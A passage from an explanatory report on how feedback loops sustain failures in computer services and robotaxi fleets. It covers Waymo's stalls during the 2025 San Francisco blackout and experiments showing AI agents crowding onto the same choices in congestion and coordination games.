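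In the simulation, a longer queue made the service more vulnerable to a temporary rise in load. The load rose to 15 requests a second for 10 minutes and then returned to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the service stayed stuck for the remaining 30 minutes. It recovered when the limit was 35, as the Markov model had predicted. The server can clear a full queue of 35 in 3.5 seconds, before clients time out, but needs 15 seconds to clear 150.

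The emulator reproduced the failure with the longer queue. Its results broadly matched the simulation, but retries made up a 20% higher share of requests after the surge, and Isaacs and colleagues did not yet know why. The Markov model's predictions of exact quantities can be much further off, especially when retries multiply the load.

Alvaro and colleagues reduced that error by adjusting the Markov model to fit short simulation runs. They used a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a 9-second timeout and three retries. The adjusted model followed the simulation closely, unlike the original. Operators in an outage often don't know how far to cut the load. The adjusted model predicted that cutting it to 8 requests a second would end the overload quickly, and a simulation confirmed this.

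Metastability also has a mathematical definition, based on escape probabilities. An escape probability is the chance that a system leaving its normal state reaches the overloaded state before it returns to normal, or the reverse. In a metastable system both chances are tiny, so the system stays near whichever state it is in. In the model, the system always recovers eventually, but recovery can take far too long to be useful.

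These methods are already in use on AWS services. Alvaro and colleagues report that they can now find and reproduce metastable behaviour within hours instead of weeks, and that models of three servers or fewer are often enough. But the detailed comparisons in both papers are with simulations and an emulator, and Isaacs and colleagues say the predictions have little practical value until a test of the real service confirms them.

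### Looking for a general pattern

Models built around retries may miss other kinds of metastable failure. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) drew on experience with a very large distributed system to look for a more general pattern. They compared two copies of a system, one in its normal starting state and one in the state left by a temporary shock. The state left by the shock is metastable if some sequence of inputs, fed to both copies, makes their outputs keep differing forever. It is strongly metastable if no later input can undo the effect.

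Their model contains only units of work moving through queues, with no stored data. They prove that a shock can have a lasting effect in such a system only if there is a feedback loop. A loop doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, though. An ordinary queue has a feedback loop, because its length depends on its earlier length, but it still empties when demand falls.

In their retry example, a server handles three requests per round, and clients resend up to three when more than four are waiting. A burst of eight requests clears, but after a burst of ten, the queue settles at seven and stays there even if nobody sends a new request, because three requests leave and three copies arrive in each round.

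Other examples behave less like ordinary overloads. In one, a large enough input makes output spike every second round from then on. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report seeing oscillations in their own data centres. Another system fails only after two inputs of particular sizes arrive in a particular order, so a test that sent larger and larger bursts could miss the failure. In a third, one trigger causes runaway output and another causes a permanent loss of throughput.

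A computer can find every metastable state of a small model by checking each state the model can reach. The examples are tiny, and nobody has shown how to build such a model of a whole data centre. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest fitting one to the diagnostic data large systems already record, but those records may contain few examples of the rare conditions that matter most.

### Proving that a system will recover

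A designer can also try to prove that a system recovers from every shock of a certain kind. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) imagine an adversary who can disrupt the system in specified ways for a limited time. They give each component a number that measures how far it is from a good state, such as the number of requests beyond what a server can handle. The designer must then prove that all these numbers return to zero and stay there.

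For this to work, the system must prioritize actions that help other components recover over actions that could disrupt them, until everything is stable. It must also treat the potentially disruptive actions as tentative and drop any that are no longer needed, so that they don't destabilize the system again. Exponential backoff has both effects in a retry storm, because it postpones retries until they are no longer needed.

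The main case study is the gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. Each active server sent regular signals, called heartbeats, to a manager program. If a server missed heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. But overloaded servers also missed heartbeats, and waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. So when some servers crashed and the rest were overloaded, the manager removed the overloaded ones before their replacements were ready. The replacements were soon overloaded too, and the cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

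The redesigned manager wakes a replacement immediately but waits before putting the silent server to sleep. The proof holds only if this delay is longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. The designer doesn't need to know in advance that overloaded servers miss heartbeats.

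In another case study, a cache is emptied and the overloaded database can't refill it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose that the web server exempt a random sample of its database requests from timeouts. Some answers would then always reach the cache, which would break the loop.

The proof for the redesigned manager depends on several assumptions:

- The shock ends, and crashed servers come back.
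- Messages between the manager and the servers arrive reliably.
- Overload disappears as soon as enough servers are active.
- The designer's estimate of the wake-up time is accurate.

On a real platform, a backlog could keep servers overloaded after the replacements arrive, or a server could take longer to wake than planned. The proof also covers only a simplified model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a case in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat and a temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A proof would not cover this loop if the designer had left temperature out of the model.

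### Testing real services and simulating fleets

An overload test on a running service includes connections that the designers never thought of, but it can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. A routine test brought down the Twitter service, even though the service was mature and continuously monitored. Operators began shedding load only about 35 minutes after the peak.

Passing such a test is limited evidence of safety. In database experiments by Huang and colleagues, the system recovered from one drop in capacity, but a drop one second longer caused a lasting outage. Each load test can take a day or more to set up and run, according to Alvaro and colleagues, so engineers can try only a few combinations of load and shock. Testing a smaller copy is safer, but according to The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures*, a copy at 10% of full scale may survive a trigger that would bring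 down the real service, because the copy's feedback loop is weaker.

Bus and taxi operators can test a whole fleet in simulation without stranding passengers, and can include rare situations. But simulated people react only as the programmers expect. A bus controller in Chicago was trained on simulated drivers who always followed its instructions at least in part, but many real drivers did not follow them. A simulation that reproduces ordinary days accurately can still be wrong about a crisis, when far more people than usual cancel, switch apps or log off.

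### When nobody knows how the users will react

To predict recovery, all these methods need some information about how users and components respond to a shock. Engineers can read the timeout and number of retries for ordinary client software from its settings, but they would have to measure the reactions of people and of AI agents that decide for themselves what to do after a failure. Measurements from normal operation aren't enough, because someone who waits for a slow page may behave differently after the fifth error. Engineers would also have to repeat the measurements, because reactions can change with experience, and include many users at once, because users who behave sensibly alone may still crowd together.

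An operator can avoid some of this work by limiting how much users' reactions can affect the service. To apply the recovery condition of Huang and colleagues, the operator needs to know only the largest possible amplification, not what each client will do. Limiting the queue length requires even less information. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, a limit of 35 requests protected the service from clients that retried five times. The same limit should work if clients retried fifty times, as long as refusing a request takes almost no processing, because the server would still answer each accepted request in about 3.5 seconds. But many of those answers would come too late if clients gave up after 2 seconds, so the operator would still have to find out how long clients will wait.

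## What happened when robotaxis all waited for the same remote helpers?

Robotaxi companies use remote assistance, in which human staff respond to requests from driverless cars whose software can't confidently choose how to proceed. A web server can easily reject a request, but a driverless car that gets no response may stay where it is, even in the middle of an intersection. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars held up buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

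### The evening of the blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but for several hours the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

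*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, on behalf of the transit agency and the police, fire and emergency departments. City staff identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Another Waymo blocked an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

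Emergency dispatchers who wanted a car moved had to wait too. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Passengers had a third queue, for customer support. Fortune (2025) describes a rider in a stationary car who gave up on it after about three minutes and walked home.

The hotline had also failed before the blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls on 8 June 2025, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

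### How many cars stalled?

Waymo reported 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 of its cars drove there. That is an average of 1.9 stops per car, so some cars stopped repeatedly, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out. Waymo did not report how many of the 829 never stalled. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, treat the number of stops as the number of cars and state that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

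The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars, so Waymo's count of two may be too low.

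The total number of stops is a poor measure of the effect on traffic. A two-minute stop counts as much as a two-hour one, and Waymo notes that some stops were unrelated to dark signals. City officials can't check this because Waymo keeps the times and places of the stops confidential. At a conference with regulators in January, the company had refused to disclose even the totals, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

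### How a small excess becomes a long wait

KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. The following illustration uses that number of operators, but its other figures are invented.

Suppose all 70 helpers are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, only 14% more than they can handle, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 14 minutes, 280 requests are waiting, and a new one must wait two minutes, long enough for the stop to count in the commission's statistics. If requests then fall to 130 a minute, the queue takes another 28 minutes to clear, because it shrinks by only 10 requests a minute.

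The real numbers must have been different. Waymo reported in its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if 7,000 crossings had all needed confirmation within one hour, that would have been about 117 requests a minute, which 70 people could have handled at 30 seconds per answer. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds or far fewer than 70 people were free to give them, unless cars often sent several requests at one signal.

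A car waiting for a remote helper doesn't reach the next dark signal, so it sends no request about that one, which limits the queue. In a retry storm, by contrast, the waiting clients themselves send more requests. Stalled robotaxis could keep a queue growing only if they caused other robotaxis to request help.

### Did stalled cars cause more stalls?

Robotaxis waiting for remote help could have prolonged their own wait by worsening the traffic. A stopped car blocks a lane, drivers swerve around it, and other robotaxis meet situations they can't resolve alone. Those robotaxis also request help, which lengthens the queue and keeps the first cars waiting longer. The evidence is stronger for some links in this possible loop than for others.

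| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dark signals led to more requests | Documented by Waymo |
| More requests led to slower answers | Documented by Waymo |
| Waiting cars added to congestion | Documented by Waymo and the city, but not how much |
| Congestion stopped more robotaxis | Partly documented: Waymo thinks it may explain some of the 1,593 stops |
| Those robotaxis sent more requests | Inferred |

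Other reasons for a stop, according to Waymo, include erratic drivers, congested merges and yielding behind a stationary vehicle. The commission's definition implies that cars in such situations needed outside help, which would complete the feedback loop. But Waymo cautions that without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain whether the help was necessary.

The stationary vehicle could be another Waymo. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points to images from the blackout that show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved more than one driverless car. But these reports don't show that one car stopped another, because several cars can be stuck at the same intersection after meeting the same dark signal.

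Even a weak loop could have mattered. In the illustration, the helpers can handle 140 requests a minute. Suppose cars send 130 a minute for reasons unrelated to stalled robotaxis. A brief surge then creates a queue, and while cars are standing in the road, every ten requests lead to one more. The total rises to 130/(1 − 0.1), or about 144 a minute, so the queue would keep growing after the surge had passed. Nobody outside Waymo has the data to estimate the real effect.

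The course of the evening also doesn't show whether the stalls sustained themselves. The city stresses that it is difficult to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the outage, which would have snarled traffic anyway. The surge after five quiet hours might mean that the system crossed a threshold, but it might also have come because night was falling at 5 p.m. Self-sustaining stalls would have continued after the power returned if the robotaxis had stayed in service, but Waymo suspended the service while many signals were still dark.

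### Removing the need to ask

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. More staff would shorten the queue, but the company also changed the cars' instructions so that fewer would join it. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and that cars that meet dark signals there don't need to contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

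An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. The alert should shorten that delay, and the message to the fleet should keep dark signals from adding requests to the queue. Waymo has published no results from a comparable blackout since.

The message covers only one kind of question. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may disobey them. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems at manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. A disaster could also produce many situations that Waymo has no message ready for.

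A fleet-wide instruction also has to reach the cars. Smith raises the possibility that a power cut could take down wireless networks, which would leave cars unable to receive the instruction or contact a helper. Removing the check also creates a safety risk, because if the instruction is wrong for some intersections, many cars could make the same mistake with no human looking at each case first.

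### One fleet instead of 829 separate cars

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many requests at once and should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. This would have been an unusually slow form of load shedding, because a robotaxi has to find somewhere to park, possibly after finishing a trip.

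Smith suggests that the order in which staff answer requests may matter as much as the number of staff. If five robotaxis in a line all ask for help, answers to the four at the back are useless until the first one moves. By then the traffic around them may have changed, so they would have to ask again. A company that treats each car as independent could spend most of its staff's time on answers that can't be used. Smith presents poor queue handling only as a speculative cause of the December jams.

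Firefighters have seen similar lines of stopped cars. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, the president of their union, described a "chain reaction" in which the first car can't handle a situation and the cars behind it stop too. At the March hearing, Waymo announced a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA. Its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

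A large fleet can be more vulnerable than a small one when a shared event makes many cars ask for help at once. On ordinary days, when cars ask for help independently, their requests average out, so a large fleet needs proportionally fewer spare helpers. By a common rule of thumb in queueing theory, the reserve grows with the square root of the workload. A company whose cars keep 9 helpers busy might employ 6 more as a reserve, while one whose cars keep 100 busy might need only 20 more. If a shared event then raises requests by half, the small company needs 13.5 of its 15 helpers, but the large one needs 150 and has 120.

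This is an argument for judging a large fleet by how it handles an emergency that affects many of its cars at once, since response times on normal days won't reveal a shortage of remote helpers. The city asked the commission to require companies to match their emergency plans to the size of their fleets and update the plans as the fleets grow. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman similarly called for additional permit requirements above a certain fleet size. But Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address.

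### When cars ran out of charge on the Fourth of July

The jam after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 involved a different shortage. More people than expected came to see the display at the Golden Gate Bridge, many by car (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures (The Next Web, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*). Some of its cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others idled until their batteries ran out, and crews had to tow them.

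Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that stalled robotaxis blocked tow trucks sent for those that had run out of power. The stalls therefore prolonged the need for towing. This is the best evidence of a loop in which dead cars prolonged the jam and so drained more batteries, but the article doesn't say how often robotaxis blocked tow trucks or whether the ones in the way had also run out of charge.

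The strength of the loop depended on how many stuck cars ran out of battery each hour and how much each dead car prolonged the jam, and nobody has published either figure. Suppose 40 robotaxis are stuck, and their remaining idling times are spread evenly between zero and eight hours. Five cars then run out of battery in each hour of gridlock. If each dead car prolongs the jam by 6 minutes, an hour of gridlock causes another half hour, and a jam that would have lasted two hours lasts four. At more than 12 minutes per dead car, each hour would cause more than another hour, and the jam would continue until tow trucks got through or few cars were left to fail.

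Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026) blames the jam on weak public transit and notes that human drivers also sat in gridlock for hours, some of them before the show had started. In a letter to the state quoted by KQED, the mayor put more responsibility on the driverless cars, saying they "became immobilized in travel lanes" and ultimately brought traffic to a standstill. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo for specific obstructions. The robotaxis clearly made the jam worse, but we can't tell from these accounts how long it would have lasted without them.

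The message Waymo developed after the blackout did not help here, because the cars were not waiting for advice about dark signals. They needed more charge in reserve or an earlier instruction to leave. Chang (2026) notes in *Executive Director's Report* that the cars obstructed traffic despite advance coordination.

Other stoppages in 2026 show less sign of a feedback loop. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in flooded streets in November. As with the Wuhan halt in March, a shared cause is enough to explain why the cars stalled at the same time.

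### Rules on hotlines and closed areas

California's new rules took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. According to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), companies must answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way communication in each car, and support emergency geofencing, in which officials mark an area that driverless cars must avoid.

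The 30-second rule applies to how long dispatchers wait for an answer, but doesn't limit how long cars wait for remote assistance. Even after a call is answered, the car may stay where it is. City staff first asked Waymo to move the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and 27 minutes later they were calling again to ask when a field team would arrive. Waymo had also opposed a fixed response time for its passenger support, arguing that staffing needs will change as fleets grow and cars become able to handle more situations alone.

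The July jam brought demands for broader standards. The mayor asked the state to make companies demonstrate four capabilities before operating at major events, according to Chang:

- keeping cars from remaining stranded in traffic lanes
- adjusting operations in real time
- giving local agencies information about operations
- proving readiness in tests instead of on public streets during the event

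The first would apply whether a car was waiting for a helper or had run out of charge.

On 8 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, which it did not consider a rare edge case. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill later that month that would direct the agency to write national emergency standards. The bill would also require companies to run a 24-hour hotline and comply with geofencing requests within two minutes. A quick geofence can keep more robotaxis from entering a jam, but it does not clear the ones already inside.

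## Do AI agents that share a road or a resource crowd together?

A robotaxi company can give each of its cars a different instruction, but AI agents (language models that choose and carry out actions for a user) often act for people who never coordinate with each other. Many of these agents run on the same few models. If thousands of commuters asked copies of one model for the fastest way to work, the copies could all reason the same way and pick the same road. In laboratory games, copies of a model often make the same choice, though the result depends on the model, how much it reasons before answering, and the exact wording of the information it gets.

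### Games in which the popular choice loses

Economists study crowding with games in which an option gets worse as more players choose it. In the El Farol problem, which Brian Arthur published in 1994, people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. In the minority game, players repeatedly pick one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. No line of reasoning can work for everyone, because if all the players followed it, they would pick the same side and lose.

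Choosing at random works much better. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that a player who picks uniformly from n options differs from a partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. If two copies of a model get the same prompt and pick each option with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, they match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + …

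Two copies of a model that picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will match 82% of the time, and copies of a model that always gives the same answer will always match. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that agents sharing one decision rule can't reach the best payoff in some games without a source of randomness.

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a flower. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

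| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Most models reasoned correctly about the third task and looked for an obscure answer. But an answer that seems obscure to one copy probably seems obscure to the other too. Telling the models that their partner was an exact copy reduced matches by only 2 percentage points. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same asymmetry in other one-shot games. Models that knew they faced copies of themselves did well when they had to match, but knowing this gave them no way to choose differently when they had to.

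Trying again doesn't necessarily lead the copies to make different choices. In tests reported in *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents had to take different objects from a shared scene. After each collision, they all changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Calling one agent the leader didn't help, because it didn't settle which object each agent should take.

### A warning that kept one road empty

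Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put 50 agents on two identical roads for 60 simulated days. Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without its reasoning mode. If n of the N commuters took a road, the trip lasted

20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split therefore gives everyone a 60-minute trip, while the trip takes 100 minutes if all 50 choose the same road. The agents chose simultaneously and could not communicate. Each saw its own road and travel time for the past five days and was prompted to consider how other drivers might react. The agents also received one of four daily broadcasts. The table gives the results of ten runs with each.

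| Broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 min |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 min |
| The same tip plus a warning | 4% | 95 min |

If the agents had simply tossed coins, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, better than with any of the broadcasts.

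Without a broadcast, the agents swung back and forth between the two roads. In one run, 29 agents took one road on the second day and 21 took the other. All 29 on the more crowded, slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents switched every day. This is delayed correction, similar to the way traffic once swung between two ARPANET links.

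The warning that many drivers were expected to follow the tip, and might congest the recommended road, caused a different failure. Agents avoided that road, and it remained nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26.4 minutes. Yet only about 7% of agents changed roads on an average day. In similar runs with 20 agents, those that did reach the emptier road typically went back the next day. When Ezaki and colleagues extended the 50-agent runs to day 100, all ten populations were still stuck.

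In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its choice, but the warning was the only difference between the setups in the last two rows of the table. The instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have made the agents especially sensitive to the warning.

### People on the same two roads

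People handled the warning much better than the agents did. Twelve groups of 20 people played 40 rounds and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes per trip. The other six got the tip and the warning and averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 agents given the same broadcasts averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The human averages are almost exactly what coin tosses would give, but not all participants chose at random. Some consistently took the road that had been emptier and others avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced. By contrast, 98 out of 100 agents that received the warning followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. The variety in human habits is a plausible reason for the even split, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. The agents also had no money at stake.

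Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups that all received the tip and the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People who took the recommended road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

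The more agents there were, the more people used the road that the agents avoided, even though they didn't know how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that 63 to 69% of the players were agents, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75%. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to fill the road the agents avoided, so the group's average travel time stayed well above 60 minutes.

In groups with ten agents, an agent's trip took nine minutes longer than a person's, even though the group average looked almost perfect. Real commuters who relied on such agents to choose their routes would lose that time. Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it seems, because some sets shared recruitment sessions and the researchers filled the groups that had more people before those that had fewer.

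### Other models and more reasoning

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road, but their agents didn't all settle on the other one. With the tip alone, about a quarter of the agents took the recommended road, and the warning halved that to 13%. The average trip grew by only 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

The cost formula explains why the increase was so small. If m is the average share of agents that take the recommended road and v is the variance of that share from day to day, the average trip lasts

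60 + 160 × [(m − 0.5)² + v] minutes

The warning moved m further from one half, which added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini. But it also made the share steadier, which saved 9.8 minutes for Claude and 5.4 for Gemini.

Reasoning helped one model and hurt another. When Ezaki and colleagues switched on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, the average trip with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 at low effort and 74.7 at medium effort. The warning still made trips longer than the tip alone in every pair of runs. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, didn't get stuck when it answered without reasoning. At its default reasoning setting, it got stuck in all ten runs, including the five in which agents received only the tip, and trips took about 90 minutes. In the run they examined, most of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers although no warning had mentioned them, so it may have arrived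 at the self-defeating forecast by itself.

### When a better model stops paying off

A stronger model can exploit the habits of weaker ones, but only while few players use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) calculate the share of players using the stronger model at which its advantage disappears in a minority game.

Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards side A and choose it with probability ½ + e. The stronger agents detect this and choose side B with probability q. On average, each weaker agent adds 2e to A's lead over B, and each stronger agent subtracts 2q − 1. If f is the share of stronger agents, A's lead per player is

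2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, B is the less popular side and the stronger agents mostly win. The lead reaches zero at

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The next table shows the average split among 100 players.

| Stronger agents | Players on side A | Players on side B | Stronger agents that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 48 | 16 of 20 |
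| 25 | 50 | 50 | tie |
| 30 | 48 | 52 | 6 of 30 |

The threshold f* is lower for a more reliable model. With q = 0.9, it falls to 0.2, and beyond that point the stronger agents lose more often because they agree more often. They could avoid these losses by splitting between the two sides. In a large population, they would then keep an advantage of up to 2e/f points a round, where a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. That advantage doesn't depend on q, so a better model would bring no further benefit.

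To see which of these happens, Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents. Some used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. The table shows the Pro agents' average points per round minus the Flash-Lite agents' average.

| Pro agents | Measured difference | Predicted if they all follow one rule | Predicted if they divide themselves |
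|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The Pro agents herded. Their advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the estimated values of e and q. The correlation between the choices of two Pro agents was 0.22 to 0.25, and the model predicts (2q − 1)² = 0.22.

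The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because the pilot used one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per setting, and the prediction of 0.14 has a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.25. The advantage of a single Pro agent, 0.11, is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The large loss with six Pro agents doesn't show that they had detected the weaker agents' habits, since six copies that choose the same side are a majority of the 11 agents whichever side they choose. By the same calculation, a shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would produce a loss of 0.28.

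### Asking too often and correcting too much

Crowding has also appeared when agents request a resource with a fixed capacity. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents each decided every round whether to request a unit. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models requested more than two units in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin toss, this would have happened in 31% of rounds.

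Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents request together. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 agents each make a request half the time, a correlation of 0.2 between any two agents' requests raises the standard deviation of the total from 5 to about 23. The average is the same, but a service would need far more spare capacity.

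Their data also point to a simpler cause, which is that many agents requested the resource too often. When the prompt described all three agents as optimists, they overloaded a single-unit resource in 89% of rounds, while cautious agents did so in 25%. Yet decisions within these groups were only weakly correlated. Overloads this frequent don't require correlated decisions, since three independent agents that each make a request 80% of the time would overload that resource in 90% of rounds. The runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, so the comparison of model sizes is uncertain.

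Agents can overreact even when they all want the same result. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 models with human groups of the same sizes from a 2011 experiment. Each player submitted a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learned by how much. Players didn't know who would correct the error. If ten players learn that the total is 50 too low and each adds 50, it ends up 450 too high.

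When groups knew the size of the error, people together corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while the models corrected 139% and so tended to overshoot the target. In groups of two or three, people needed an average of 4.3 rounds to reach the target, and the models needed 5.0 to 11.3. When players learned only the direction of the error, the models were slightly faster than people in these small groups, so more precise feedback helped people but often not the models.

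People also improved from game to game, and some learned to let others adjust. In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game, but no model ever did. Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to keep its number more often. Groups often solved the most games when the model kept its number some of the time, rather than almost never or almost always. The other models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, were already old by 2026.

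### Copying what earlier agents chose

Agents that can see each other's choices may also copy them, which creates positive feedback. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 48 newly generated songs. In turn, each agent chose four songs by title, read the lyrics and recommended any it liked. In some populations, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received. The experiment covered 13 models and 168,480 agents.

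Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution of recommendations moved from the one it produced without counts. With songs in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as in a 2006 experiment with people. When popular songs came first, it was about four times as large. In that version, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models.

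Human groups tended to correct their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 groups, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The model populations showed no consistent correction. The comparison is loose, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics. Songs also have no capacity limit. If agents recommended restaurants or charging stations in this way, the same loop could fill a few and leave others empty, but that is an inference.

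### Do stronger models act more alike?

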